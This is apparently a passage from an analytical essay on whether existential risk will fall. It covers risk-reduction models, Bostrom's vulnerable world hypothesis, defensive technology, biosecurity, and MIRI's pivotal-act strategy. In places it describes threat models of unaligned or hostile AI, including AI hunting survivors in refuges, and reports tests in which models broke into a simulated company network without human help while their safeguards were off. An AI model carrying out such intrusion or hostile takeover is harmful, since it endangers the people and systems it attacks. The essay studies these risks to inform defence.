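Someone who doubts the hypothesis may still have to take it seriously. If they give 10% credence to one century of peril followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and 90% to a constant risk of 20% per century, the 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 20*v*. Nearly all of that value comes from the case they think unlikely. At 1% credence, the cut is worth about 2*v*, still twenty times what it would be worth if they were certain the danger would last. At 0.01% credence, the hypothesis adds only 0.02*v*.

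Thorstad accepts that, on many assumptions about how good the future would be, even a one-in-a-million credence in a strong version of the hypothesis can make reducing risk astronomically valuable. But he argues that the future might be bad, or the right moral theory might give less weight to people who don't exist yet, and that each such doubt reduces the expected value by another factor of ten. He also points out that knowing how much credence would be enough is not a reason to have that much.

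*Charting the precipice*, from Rethink Priorities, sets out 18 premises that believers in the AI-centred version of this view have to assume. They fall into four groups: that risk is high now, that aligned AI would greatly reduce it, that the resulting future would be long and good, and that morality makes such a future overwhelmingly important. The paper recommends a low credence in the full set of premises, and warns that anyone who relies on this view alone must be willing to let probabilities below 1% drive their decisions.

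Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make almost any conclusion look improbable. Eighteen independent premises at 90% each give 15%, while at 75% each they give 0.6%. But Rethink Priorities says that some of the premises may be unnecessary, and many of them are probably correlated. Two of the groups have nothing to do with whether the danger is temporary. Someone could be sure that risk will fall for good and still reject the full set of premises because they expect the lives of farmed and wild animals to make the future bad. The low credence is therefore a reason to doubt that reducing existential risk outweighs everything else, but much weaker evidence that the danger will last.

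### Moving through the danger faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer the most developed argument that does not depend on AI. They ask whether faster technological growth raises or lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, and consider three cases.

In the simplest, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Let *A* be the level of technology, δ(*A*) the hazard at that level, and *Ȧ* the speed at which technology advances. The total hazard is

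$$X = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

Each level of technology adds to the total risk according to its yearly hazard multiplied by the time humanity spends there. Suppose a level carries a hazard of 0.2% a year. The chance of catastrophe is 18% if humanity takes a hundred years to get through it, and about 10% if it takes fifty. Faster growth can therefore lower the total risk even when it raises next year's hazard by bringing a riskier level sooner. Stopping is the worst choice, since it keeps the hazard above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

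This case assumes the time of perils hypothesis and gives no evidence for it. If the total hazard is infinite anyway, a temporary burst of growth makes no difference to long-run survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that, on this model alone, speeding up growth would rest on "the blind hope" that the trend eventually reverses.

The result also assumes that everything that affects risk speeds up together. In the paper's counterexample, the hazard is *A* multiplied by a safety factor, (1 + *t*)⁻², which improves with time regardless of technology. If *A* grows like (1 + *t*)^0.5, the total hazard is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of lasting for ever, but if *A* grows like (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total is infinite and the chance is zero. Treaties and inspection systems may work like this safety factor, because better laboratory equipment doesn't speed up diplomatic negotiations.

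### Rich societies can buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second case supplies a reason for the risk to fall. Society can now give up some of what it could consume in order to be safer, by banning a dangerous product, for example, or paying to detect new diseases. Let *x* be the share of possible consumption that it keeps, so that *x* = 1 means it gives up nothing. In the December 2024 version of the paper, the hazard is

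$$\delta_t = \bar\delta\,A_t^{\alpha}\,x_t^{\beta}, \qquad \beta > \alpha > 0,\quad \beta > 1$$

δ̄ sets the overall scale of the hazard. Because α is above zero, better technology always makes the world more dangerous unless people respond. Because β is larger than α, they can always lower the hazard by holding their consumption constant and spending all further growth on safety. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard, and halving *x* divides it by four. Doing both leaves consumption unchanged and halves the hazard. Because β exceeds 1, each further cut of the same size in *x* reduces the hazard by less than the last.

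The best policy makes risk rise and then fall. A poor society gains a lot from extra consumption and has less to lose, so it accepts new dangers. As it gets richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more. At some point it starts giving up a growing share of its consumption for safety, and the risk falls. Economists call this hump a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed a similar one for pollution.

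Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Humanity has a chance of lasting forever only if γ is above 1. At exactly 1, the hazard shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, which is too slow, and below 1 it settles at a constant level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics.

Policy also strengthens the case for growth. Faster growth brings forward the time when society is rich enough to be careful, and the prospect of a richer future gives people more reason to protect it now. One simulation starts in 1949 and assumes growth of 2% a year and a hazard of about 0.1% a year today. In it, the hazard begins to fall around 2049, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. These figures are only illustrative, because Trammell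 and Aschenbrenner chose some of the parameters to produce today's hazard and a turning point around 2049.

Thorstad calls an earlier version of this argument one of the best for the time of perils hypothesis, but *High risk, low reward* raises several objections to it. One is that consumption causes the risk in that version, whereas most people who think risk is high blame technology such as AI and engineered pathogens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model survives the criticism, and they seem right on this point, since in it the level of technology raises the hazard directly.

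His other objections still apply. Safety technology can itself be dangerous. A system for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it, and Ord thinks developing such a system could do more harm than good. If most safety technology were like that, β might not exceed α, and society could not end the danger by spending more on safety.

Thorstad also doubts that the world will choose the best policy. Safety benefits everyone, so each country would prefer the others to pay for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly avoid this problem, because the hazard in their model falls even if the planner cares very little about the distant future. But they assume a single planner, and two rivals who each fear falling behind could both get richer for a century without either slowing down.

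### When speed itself is dangerous

The third case is transition risk, where the danger comes from developing technology and not from having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the speed of progress to the hazard:

$$\delta_t = \bar\delta\,A_t^{\alpha}\,\dot A_t^{\zeta}\,x_t^{\beta}$$

With policy held fixed, the risk in each step of progress is the hazard multiplied by the time the step takes, so it varies with *Ȧ* to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is 0, speed doesn't add to the hazard, and doubling the speed halves the risk of each step, as before. If ζ is 1, as in the Russian roulette model, speed doesn't directly affect the risk of each step. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles that risk, perhaps because people have less time to learn from one experiment before they start the next. In a 2025 presentation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that acceleration may still lower the total risk when ζ is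 above 1, because people who expect faster growth choose safer policies. In general, acceleration could raise or lower the total risk.

In a world with both kinds of risk, the growth rate that minimises risk may be finite, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk. This comes from the December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). They add in the abstract that this rate "may easily be high". 2PM, writing for business executives, concludes that slowing down usually makes civilisation less safe.

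That doesn't follow. Suppose that at today's speed, each step of progress carries one unit of state risk and four units of transition risk, with ζ at 2. Halving the speed doubles the state risk to two and halves the transition risk to two, so the total falls from five to four. Slowing down further would raise the total again, and stopping would eventually be fatal. The best growth rate here is positive, as the paper says, but half the present one. To know whether to speed up or slow down, people would need to know how the two kinds of risk compare today, and they can't learn that from the model.

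Growth can also make a danger start sooner without making it end sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats speeding science up by a year as adding a year to the time of perils. To lower extinction risk overall, a programme that did this would therefore also have to cut the yearly risk by about 2%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner get a more favourable answer because, in their main cases, faster progress also makes safety arrive sooner.

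### How much depends on AI

All these arguments would look different if advanced AI were certain to arrive soon and to be aligned. *High risk, low reward* sets AI aside in a footnote because the topic raises too many questions for one paper. In a version of the paper for an online forum, Thorstad said that if the other arguments fail, the argument about superintelligence becomes more important.

Without AI, there would still be some reason to think the danger is temporary, but the case would be weaker and the danger would take longer to pass. Several of Shulman's causes would still operate, particularly the defences against disease, though his mechanism for keeping policies stable over very long periods would be gone. The danger would also be smaller, since subtracting AI's one in ten from Ord's one in six leaves a risk of about 7% this century.

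The growth model still gives a reason to expect risk to fall, but slowly. With the parameters in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard eventually declines by 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. At that pace, a fall from 20% a century to 0.01%, which produced the large gains in Thorstad's table, would take about 1,900 years. This is better than nineteen centuries at a constant 20%, because the risk shrinks throughout, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely in the simulation. But the decline is gradual, with no clear moment when the danger ends.

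If technology grew by 20% a year instead of 2%, the same fall would take about 190 years. Probably only AI that does most of the research could sustain such growth. So even the economic argument implies a short time of perils only if something like advanced AI is developed.

The model's favourable assumptions are also least reliable under growth of that kind. AI might speed up the development of weapons before that of defences, and laws and treaties would have to keep up with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) analyses a world run by transformative AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk, in which faster growth raises the extinction hazard. Rethink Priorities lists milder disappointments, in which aligned AI makes people richer but not much safer, or gets them through the present danger but not through a later one.

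A quick, deep and lasting fall in risk therefore depends mostly on people aligning the first very capable systems, on those systems being able to protect against the other dangers, and on that protection staying in place. Someone who gave each condition a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all three at 34%. That is too low to count on the danger passing, but high enough that, with the most favourable figures in Thorstad's table, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth almost seventy centuries.

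## Could protection outpace destructive technology?

In every hopeful account of how the acute risk period ends, a person or an AI system invents protection against disease, cyberattack and misused AI. This works only if such protection is possible and arrives in time. A civilisation that discovers a cheap weapon first may not survive long enough to develop the defence, and there may be no defence against some weapons.

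### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

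His main example is a world of "easy nukes". Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. The physicist Leo Szilard could not have known that when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Suppose a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make a bomb. Governments could ban physics or confiscate batteries, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method, and among billions of people a few hundred would each destroy a city out of hatred or curiosity, or for ransom.

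The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't watch and stop individuals reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
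- People's motives vary widely. Many act from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is much lower than existential catastrophe. A vulnerable world could lose more than a billion people and still recover, so the hypothesis could be true even if no invention ever threatened humanity's whole future. Bostrom set the threshold low because he wanted to know what would justify drastic precautions.

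He sorts vulnerabilities into four types:

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use destructive weapons | Missile submarines become easy to track, so whichever nuclear power strikes first survives | Global governance |
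| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight damage | Warming of 15–20°C instead of about 3°C | Global governance |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger | A physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

The hidden danger is the least familiar of these, but there is a close historical parallel. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Their predecessors had calculated whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the lithium calculation and not in that one.

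### Policing everyone

Bostrom finds most remedies too weak. Stopping all invention is unrealistic, and he thinks the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Making people less destructive would barely help against easily made weapons. He estimates that halving the number of malicious people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would cut that risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many malicious users a new weapon would need to cause a catastrophe. If the number could fall anywhere between one and a million, with each factor of ten equally likely, the range spans six factors of ten. Halving the number of malicious people covers only 0.3 of one factor, or 5% of the range.

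The remaining protections are extremely effective policing within countries and strong governance between them. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans the recordings for preparations for mass destruction, and officers review whatever it flags. At $140 a person each year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. It might have to be in place before the weapon exists, because there could be as little as a few days' warning.

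Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question. He declines to weigh the benefits of surveillance against its harms, and he doesn't say that the world should build such a system. Futurism reports that he spoke of "huge downsides and indeed massive risks" at a TED conference. One risk is that the system could keep a tyrant in power permanently.

Hobson and Corry (2023) go further in *Existential security*, asking who would decide what humanity's safety requires. Governments usually justify emergency powers by pointing to a direct threat, but a risk can be distant and uncertain, so it could be used to justify almost anything. Hobson and Corry fear that a global security elite would pursue its own interests in humanity's name. That danger is a further drawback of Bostrom's remedy, though it doesn't make a black ball any less likely.

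*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a world state with total surveillance would not reduce the danger. States were responsible for the human actions that came closest to killing 15% of the world's people. The essay's examples include the Mongol conquests and the Khmer Rouge, which executed nearly 20% of Cambodia's population. A world state would have no rivals to restrain it, and its victims would have nowhere to flee.

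It might also create the people it was built to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it. Bostrom's arithmetic also limits the idea's importance. If halving the number of such people lowers the risk by only 5% or 10%, doubling it should raise the risk by about as much.

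### Is invention really like drawing balls?

Ćirković also thinks the urn is too crude a model. Engineers build new technologies out of existing ones, so researchers could map the "tech tree" in advance and locate the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. A good map would help governments decide what to discourage, but it would also show malicious people where to look. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, suggests that naming a danger can help bring it about, and that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired some founders of the leading AI companies.

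Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without new policing or governance. He believed this for most of his life but now has doubts. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand to show how a world could be vulnerable without its inhabitants knowing. Nobody there has ever seen a fire, and the idea would seem absurd until someone understood the chemistry and lit the whole surface.

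But he also points out that vulnerability isn't fixed by the laws of physics. Whether a germ can start a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems, which vaccines can change. An invention that would be a black ball in one world may be a grey ball in a better-protected one.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* bases its optimism on the possibility that protection could outpace destruction. Strict surveillance of laboratories might prevent bioterrorism, but so might cheap vaccines or better protective equipment. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, people should research quickly and on many fronts to shorten the time they are exposed before each antidote arrives. The essay infers that antidotes exist by assuming that a technologically mature civilisation would be stable, which someone worried about a black ball would doubt. Bostrom allows that destructive technology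 might keep the advantage even at maturity. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, suggests that growing complexity could make a world fragile enough to fail even without a black ball.

### Defence without a world government

Bostrom's mildest proposal is differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people eventually invent everything that can be invented, the order of invention matters. For example, researchers can help improve disease monitoring instead of working on cheaper uranium enrichment. Bostrom thinks this gains time but can't solve cases where the defence is much harder to build than the weapon.

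Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, hopes for much more from defensive technology. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit won't automatically lead it in the right direction. He calls his alternative d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wants technology to keep people safe without our having to assume that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He argues that free societies can look after themselves when defence is easy, but that people tend to end up ruled by whoever is strongest when it is hard.

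He illustrates this with a pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring and open analysis of social media have already stopped two earlier outbreaks. A day after scientists sequence the new virus, a pocket device can detect it in a single breath, and any modern medical facility can make the vaccine within weeks. Most people do very little, because filters already clean the air indoors. About 60% put on a mask when their device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the disease dies out in two months without anyone having to be tracked.

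Nielsen notes that much of safety is a public good. A restaurant that filters its air also protects people who never eat there, so it has too little reason to pay for the filters. He suggests taxing dangerous technology. Buterin prefers liability, and would even hold the owners of hacked equipment responsible when an AI uses it to cause a catastrophe, so that they have a reason to secure it. Incentives also matter in the long term, and *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* doubts that a culture of building defensive technology would survive until 2200 if incentives worked against it.

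*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about protection outpacing destructive technology because defences would have to work in every relevant domain. If five kinds of weapon each had an independent 90% chance of meeting an adequate defence, the chance that all five did would be only 59%. Requiring every defence to work is too strict if some failures would be survivable, but success in one domain still wouldn't be enough.

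The objection Buterin found most compelling is that filters and vaccines might take decades to spread, while superintelligence might be a few years away. In 2025 he therefore suggested that governments acquire the means to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026) reports that by November 2026 he thought slowing AI was hopeless and was warning that safety might be limited to a few. *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he wants wider defensive capacity and broader access to open-weight models, which anyone, including attackers, can download and run.

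In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that people can influence which uses of AI arrive first. Rapid progress makes this easier, because many uses become possible within a short period and bringing one forward by a few months can change the order. They favour tools that improve forecasting and judgment, tools that help rivals negotiate and check each other's promises, and tools aimed at particular risks, such as automated safety research. Developers could bring these forward by collecting the right training data, building the surrounding software or paying for computing time. It is harder to keep the underlying ability from also helping attackers, since anyone running a system that is good at finding weaknesses can use it for attack or defence.

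### When both sides get stronger

Giving everyone better tools might therefore help attackers or defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that it often helps attackers first and defenders later. In their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment by both sides favours attack when investment is low and defence when it is high.

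The cyber case is the easier one to follow. As an explanation on the security website War on the Rocks puts it, better search first helps attackers find flaws that defenders have missed. Eventually the defenders find everything, and attackers have nothing left to exploit. A small invented model shows the turn. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. The number of flaws that only the attackers know about is, on average,

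$$100\,p\,(1-p)$$

This gives 9 flaws when *p* is 10%, 25 when it is 50%, 9 again at 90%, and 1 at 99%. More searching helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and helps defenders after that. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and even when *p* is 99%, there is a 63% chance that at least one remains open. That chance doesn't fall below 10% until *p* reaches 99.9%.

The model also assumes that defenders immediately repair every flaw they find, on every machine. If 5% of computers never receive a repair, they stay exposed no matter how good the search for flaws becomes, and the published repair may show attackers where to look. The model fits biology even less well. Software has a finite number of flaws, but there are too many possible diseases to address one by one, and protecting people from a disease means making and delivering a vaccine.

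Some writers think the idea of an offence-defence balance is misleading. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that technologies have no fixed balance, and that peace comes more from statecraft than from invention. It gives the example of missile defence, which can be destabilising because a country that expects to stop a weakened retaliation may feel safer striking first. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. A strong defensive advantage is best for them, but a moderate offensive advantage is worse than a large one, because with a moderate advantage deterrence requires heavy spending and any war is big. So partial progress towards defence could leave rival states worse off. Neither argument applies well to a lone terrorist, who isn't part of any system of deterrence, and the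 first makes a partial exception for biology.

History is slightly reassuring. According to *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?*, the writer Maxwell Tabarrok finds that attack and defence have both improved greatly in computer security and biosecurity without much change in the balance between them. He also cites the lack of a long-run trend in deaths from conflict. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* responds that such deaths don't measure the balance. For example, few people have died in nuclear attacks since 1945, even though no one can shoot down most of the missiles.

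### Stopping a pandemic

Buterin's hope looks best in biology, because many of the defences, such as air filters, are almost useless for attack. But failure could also be worst there. Bostrom gives the example of a germ that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions after one release. He thinks a world in which only one such group has to succeed would probably be devastated within a few years.

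Detecting an outbreak early gives people more time to respond. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in wastewater and look for anything growing exponentially, even if nobody has seen it before. If infections double every three days, noticing an outbreak when one person in 100,000 is infected, instead of one in 1,000, gains about twenty days. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt distinguishes fast "wildfire" pandemics from "stealth" pandemics, which spread widely before causing obvious illness. HIV, for example, spread among people for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. Sequencing helps most against stealth pandemics, because people would notice a wildfire pandemic from its symptoms anyway.

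An outbreak shrinks when each case causes, on average, fewer than one other. If a case would otherwise cause *R* new ones, defences have to prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of infections. That is two-thirds when *R* is 3, and 93% when *R* is 15, which is typical of measles. Cleaning the air can help before anyone notices the outbreak. One method is far-UVC, ultraviolet light that inactivates microbes but barely penetrates skin. Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested it in a room-sized chamber while continuously releasing bacteria. The light cut airborne bacteria by 98%, equivalent to replacing all the air 184 times an hour. Hospital isolation rooms usually have about 12 air changes an hour. The chamber had no people breathing and talking at close range, so infections would probably fall by less.

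Protective equipment matters most for the people who supply food, water and electricity. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted half-face respirator cuts exposure tenfold and a full-face one fiftyfold. Workers can reuse these respirators for months, so a government could stockpile enough for every essential worker before it knew what the next disease would be. Workers still have to take them off to eat and sleep, and they go home to their families, so respirators work better when combined with clean air.

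DNA synthesis screening is meant to prevent outbreaks from starting. Companies that make DNA to order check each sequence against known dangers and check who is buying. But a buyer can go to whichever supplier is least careful, and machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory could bypass suppliers altogether. Bostrom would leave synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. Screening software also has to keep up with AI. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that the software had missed some AI-designed versions of harmful proteins. After they helped developers improve it, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

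None of these measures needs to be perfect if there are several. If screening stopped nine attempts in ten and the other defences contained nine releases in ten, only one attempt in a hundred would cause a pandemic. The real figure would be higher, because a capable attacker would look for something that defeats both. But avoiding an irrecoverable catastrophe requires less than avoiding a pandemic, since it is enough that essential services survive and that enough people in enough places stay healthy. Stockpiled respirators could help considerably with both.

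### Mirror life

All known organisms build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists, several of whom had hoped to make mirror cells, warned in *Science* against doing so. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to recognise such bacteria, and most of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check couldn't attack them. The scientists thought creating one would take at least a decade.

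The layered defences work poorly against mirror bacteria. Filters and masks protect people indoors, but not crops, forests or soil. Reducing *R* might not stop the bacteria either, because they might multiply in the environment without passing from person to person. Doctors might find drugs that work, but nobody could treat every field. Once established, mirror bacteria might be impossible to remove.

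The reliable protection against mirror life is not to create it, which looks achievable. Much of the medical promise lies in individual mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell, so few people would lose much if work on creating such cells stopped. But this protection lasts only while creating mirror life is difficult. If AI and better laboratory equipment let thousands of groups do it, mirror life would become the kind of danger that Bostrom thinks only policing can stop.

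### Finding every flaw

Software is the best test of the claim that attackers have the advantage at first and defenders later, because AI is now increasing investment in both attack and defence.

The most encouraging evidence is an Anthropic project described in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes repairing bugs first. A proof is better than a search for bugs because it can rule out a whole class of flaws, including ones nobody has thought of. Such proofs used to take too much work for almost anyone, and the one for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. But each proof covers only the property it proves. For example, one shows that certain test programs built from a library can't crash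 with a memory error on any input up to a set size, and doesn't protect against a stolen password or a badly configured server.

On the attacking side, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* in December 2026. The two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help, although the network had no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. In April, no model had yet beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network. The test favoured the attacker because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start. A company with AI systems watching its own network might do much better, though few companies have defences that good.

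October's emergency over PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, shows both effects. Security researchers found two critical flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models and reported them, and the language's developers released fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. In that sense, defenders found the flaws first. But according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, word of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

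Together these events fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, and much of the world's old software is still in the stage where attackers gain. New software could move past that stage fairly soon if proofs become cheap enough to be routine. Hospitals, power stations and small companies replace their systems slowly, so they will probably remain exposed for years after the tools to protect them exist. Most cyberattacks are recoverable, so the greatest concern during that period is an attack that enables something worse, such as the theft of a dangerous AI model.

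### Refuges

If defences fail, some people might survive in places the catastrophe doesn't reach. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa enforced a strict quarantine and the territory had no deaths from the disease. Neighbouring Western Samoa let a ship with sick passengers dock, and more than a fifth of the population died. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2020) ranked island countries as refuges from an extreme pandemic and put Australia, New Zealand and Iceland at the top.

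Purpose-built shelters have a narrower use, since they prevent extinction only if a catastrophe kills nearly everyone outside and spares those inside. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), Nick Beckstead doubted that new shelters would add much, partly because submarines, government bunkers and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection. New shelters could still be an inexpensive safeguard against a disease or a few years without sunlight. They would be little use against hostile AI that stayed in control outside, since it could keep searching for them indefinitely.

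### Beyond Earth

A settlement on another planet would be a refuge from an asteroid, a supervolcano or a nuclear winter on Earth. The journey to Mars takes months, so it would act as a quarantine for fast-acting diseases, though not for one that stays hidden for years. The settlement would also need to be able to survive without Earth. If it relied on Earth for medicines or microchips, a catastrophe on Earth would eventually destroy it too.

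Distance doesn't protect against anything that travels as information. A radio signal reaches Mars in 3 to 22 minutes, and it can carry a hostile AI system, instructions for a weapon or a destructive ideology. Settlers will also bring their own AI and laboratories. Ord's risk estimates for this century for engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural disasters add up to about 3.6%. If a self-sufficient settlement already existed and eliminated all of these risks, it would reduce his total existential risk of one in six by a little over a fifth. Most of the rest comes from unaligned AI.

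Space settlement might also add dangers. Émile Torres, in *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018), argues that people spread across space would diverge in their bodies, cultures and beliefs until they no longer trusted or understood each other. No government could keep order over such distances, because its messages and police would take years to arrive. Each civilisation would have reason to fear an attack by weapons it couldn't stop, and therefore to strike first. This is Bostrom's "safe first strike" on a larger scale, without any prospect of the global governance that is supposed to prevent it.

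In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney shares Ord's worry that asteroid deflection could be used as a weapon, and warns that independent settlements within the solar system could become Earth's military rivals. He argues that humanity should give up large-scale settlement and use space mainly to look after Earth.

Ćirković replied to Torres in 2019 that this Hobbesian picture is unpersuasive, and that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Distance also hinders attackers. At a tenth of the speed of light, a weapon would take more than forty years to reach even the nearest star. The attacker couldn't be sure of destroying every settlement, and the survivors might retaliate. This is a better answer to Torres than to Deudney, because within the solar system an attack could arrive in months and there would be few places to hide. Early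 settlement, with two or three inhabited worlds close together, could therefore create much of the new danger before it provides much safety.

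## Could one actor end the danger with a decisive technical step?

Air filters, refuges and repaired software would do little to stop someone from building an unaligned superintelligence. In 2017 MIRI was looking for a way to make sure that nobody could build one. In the first three steps of its eight-step argument, it reasoned backward from a good long-run future to an early end to the acute risk period. The other five steps describe the most likely way to reach that end, in which a careful AI project uses its lead over everyone else to complete one decisive task.

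### The rest of MIRI's chain

The fourth link is a technology that can end the danger. MIRI thought several future technologies might do this, but didn't name them. The fifth link is an AGI that develops this technology, because MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other invention powerful enough. The AGI would be "task-directed", meaning it would do only the limited jobs its operators gave it.

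The sixth link is "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the capabilities it needs to end the danger. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that "minimal" refers to the capabilities, because some people misread the phrase as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little safety work as possible. Developers should make alignment their top priority and over-engineer the system for safety, so that it fails safely even if it turns out much smarter than they intended. They should also limit its capabilities to what the job requires, because each extra capability makes alignment harder and adds ways to fail.

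The seventh link is a project that has a technological lead and deeply understands its system. MIRI wanted the project to have strong security, enough resources and a commitment to the common good, and to keep its research secret. Everyone in command would have to understand how dangerous the work was, and non-technical managers could not object if the technical leaders needed to delete the code or abandon the project. The lead matters because safety work takes time. If the nearest rival is nine months behind and the safety work takes six, the project has three months left to develop the decisive technology and use it.

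The developers should understand the system well enough to explain which problems each part is working on and why the parts are safe together. MIRI compares this to secure software, whose designers can give a simple account of why it has no unforeseen weaknesses. The eighth link is to choose approaches to AGI that make such an account possible. MIRI expected that aligning most other approaches afterwards would delay developers by several years, which would use up almost any lead. Its own research aimed at this last link, and it believed no existing project met all its conditions.

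### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls a decisive step of this kind a pivotal act. The AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital's entry *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". In practice, researchers use the term for an action that secures a good outcome or makes one far more likely.

The definition is deliberately strict because people can argue that almost any useful work indirectly helps humanity survive. Arbital excludes, for example, curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, because neither resolves the alignment problem. It compares the future to dealing cards until an ace appears, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a hostile one. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises the chance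 of a red ace from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal.

One of Arbital's examples is an AI that makes digital copies of fifty human researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. In a week, each copy would have about 190 years to work on alignment. This would greatly improve the odds, but it wouldn't end the danger because the copies might still fail.

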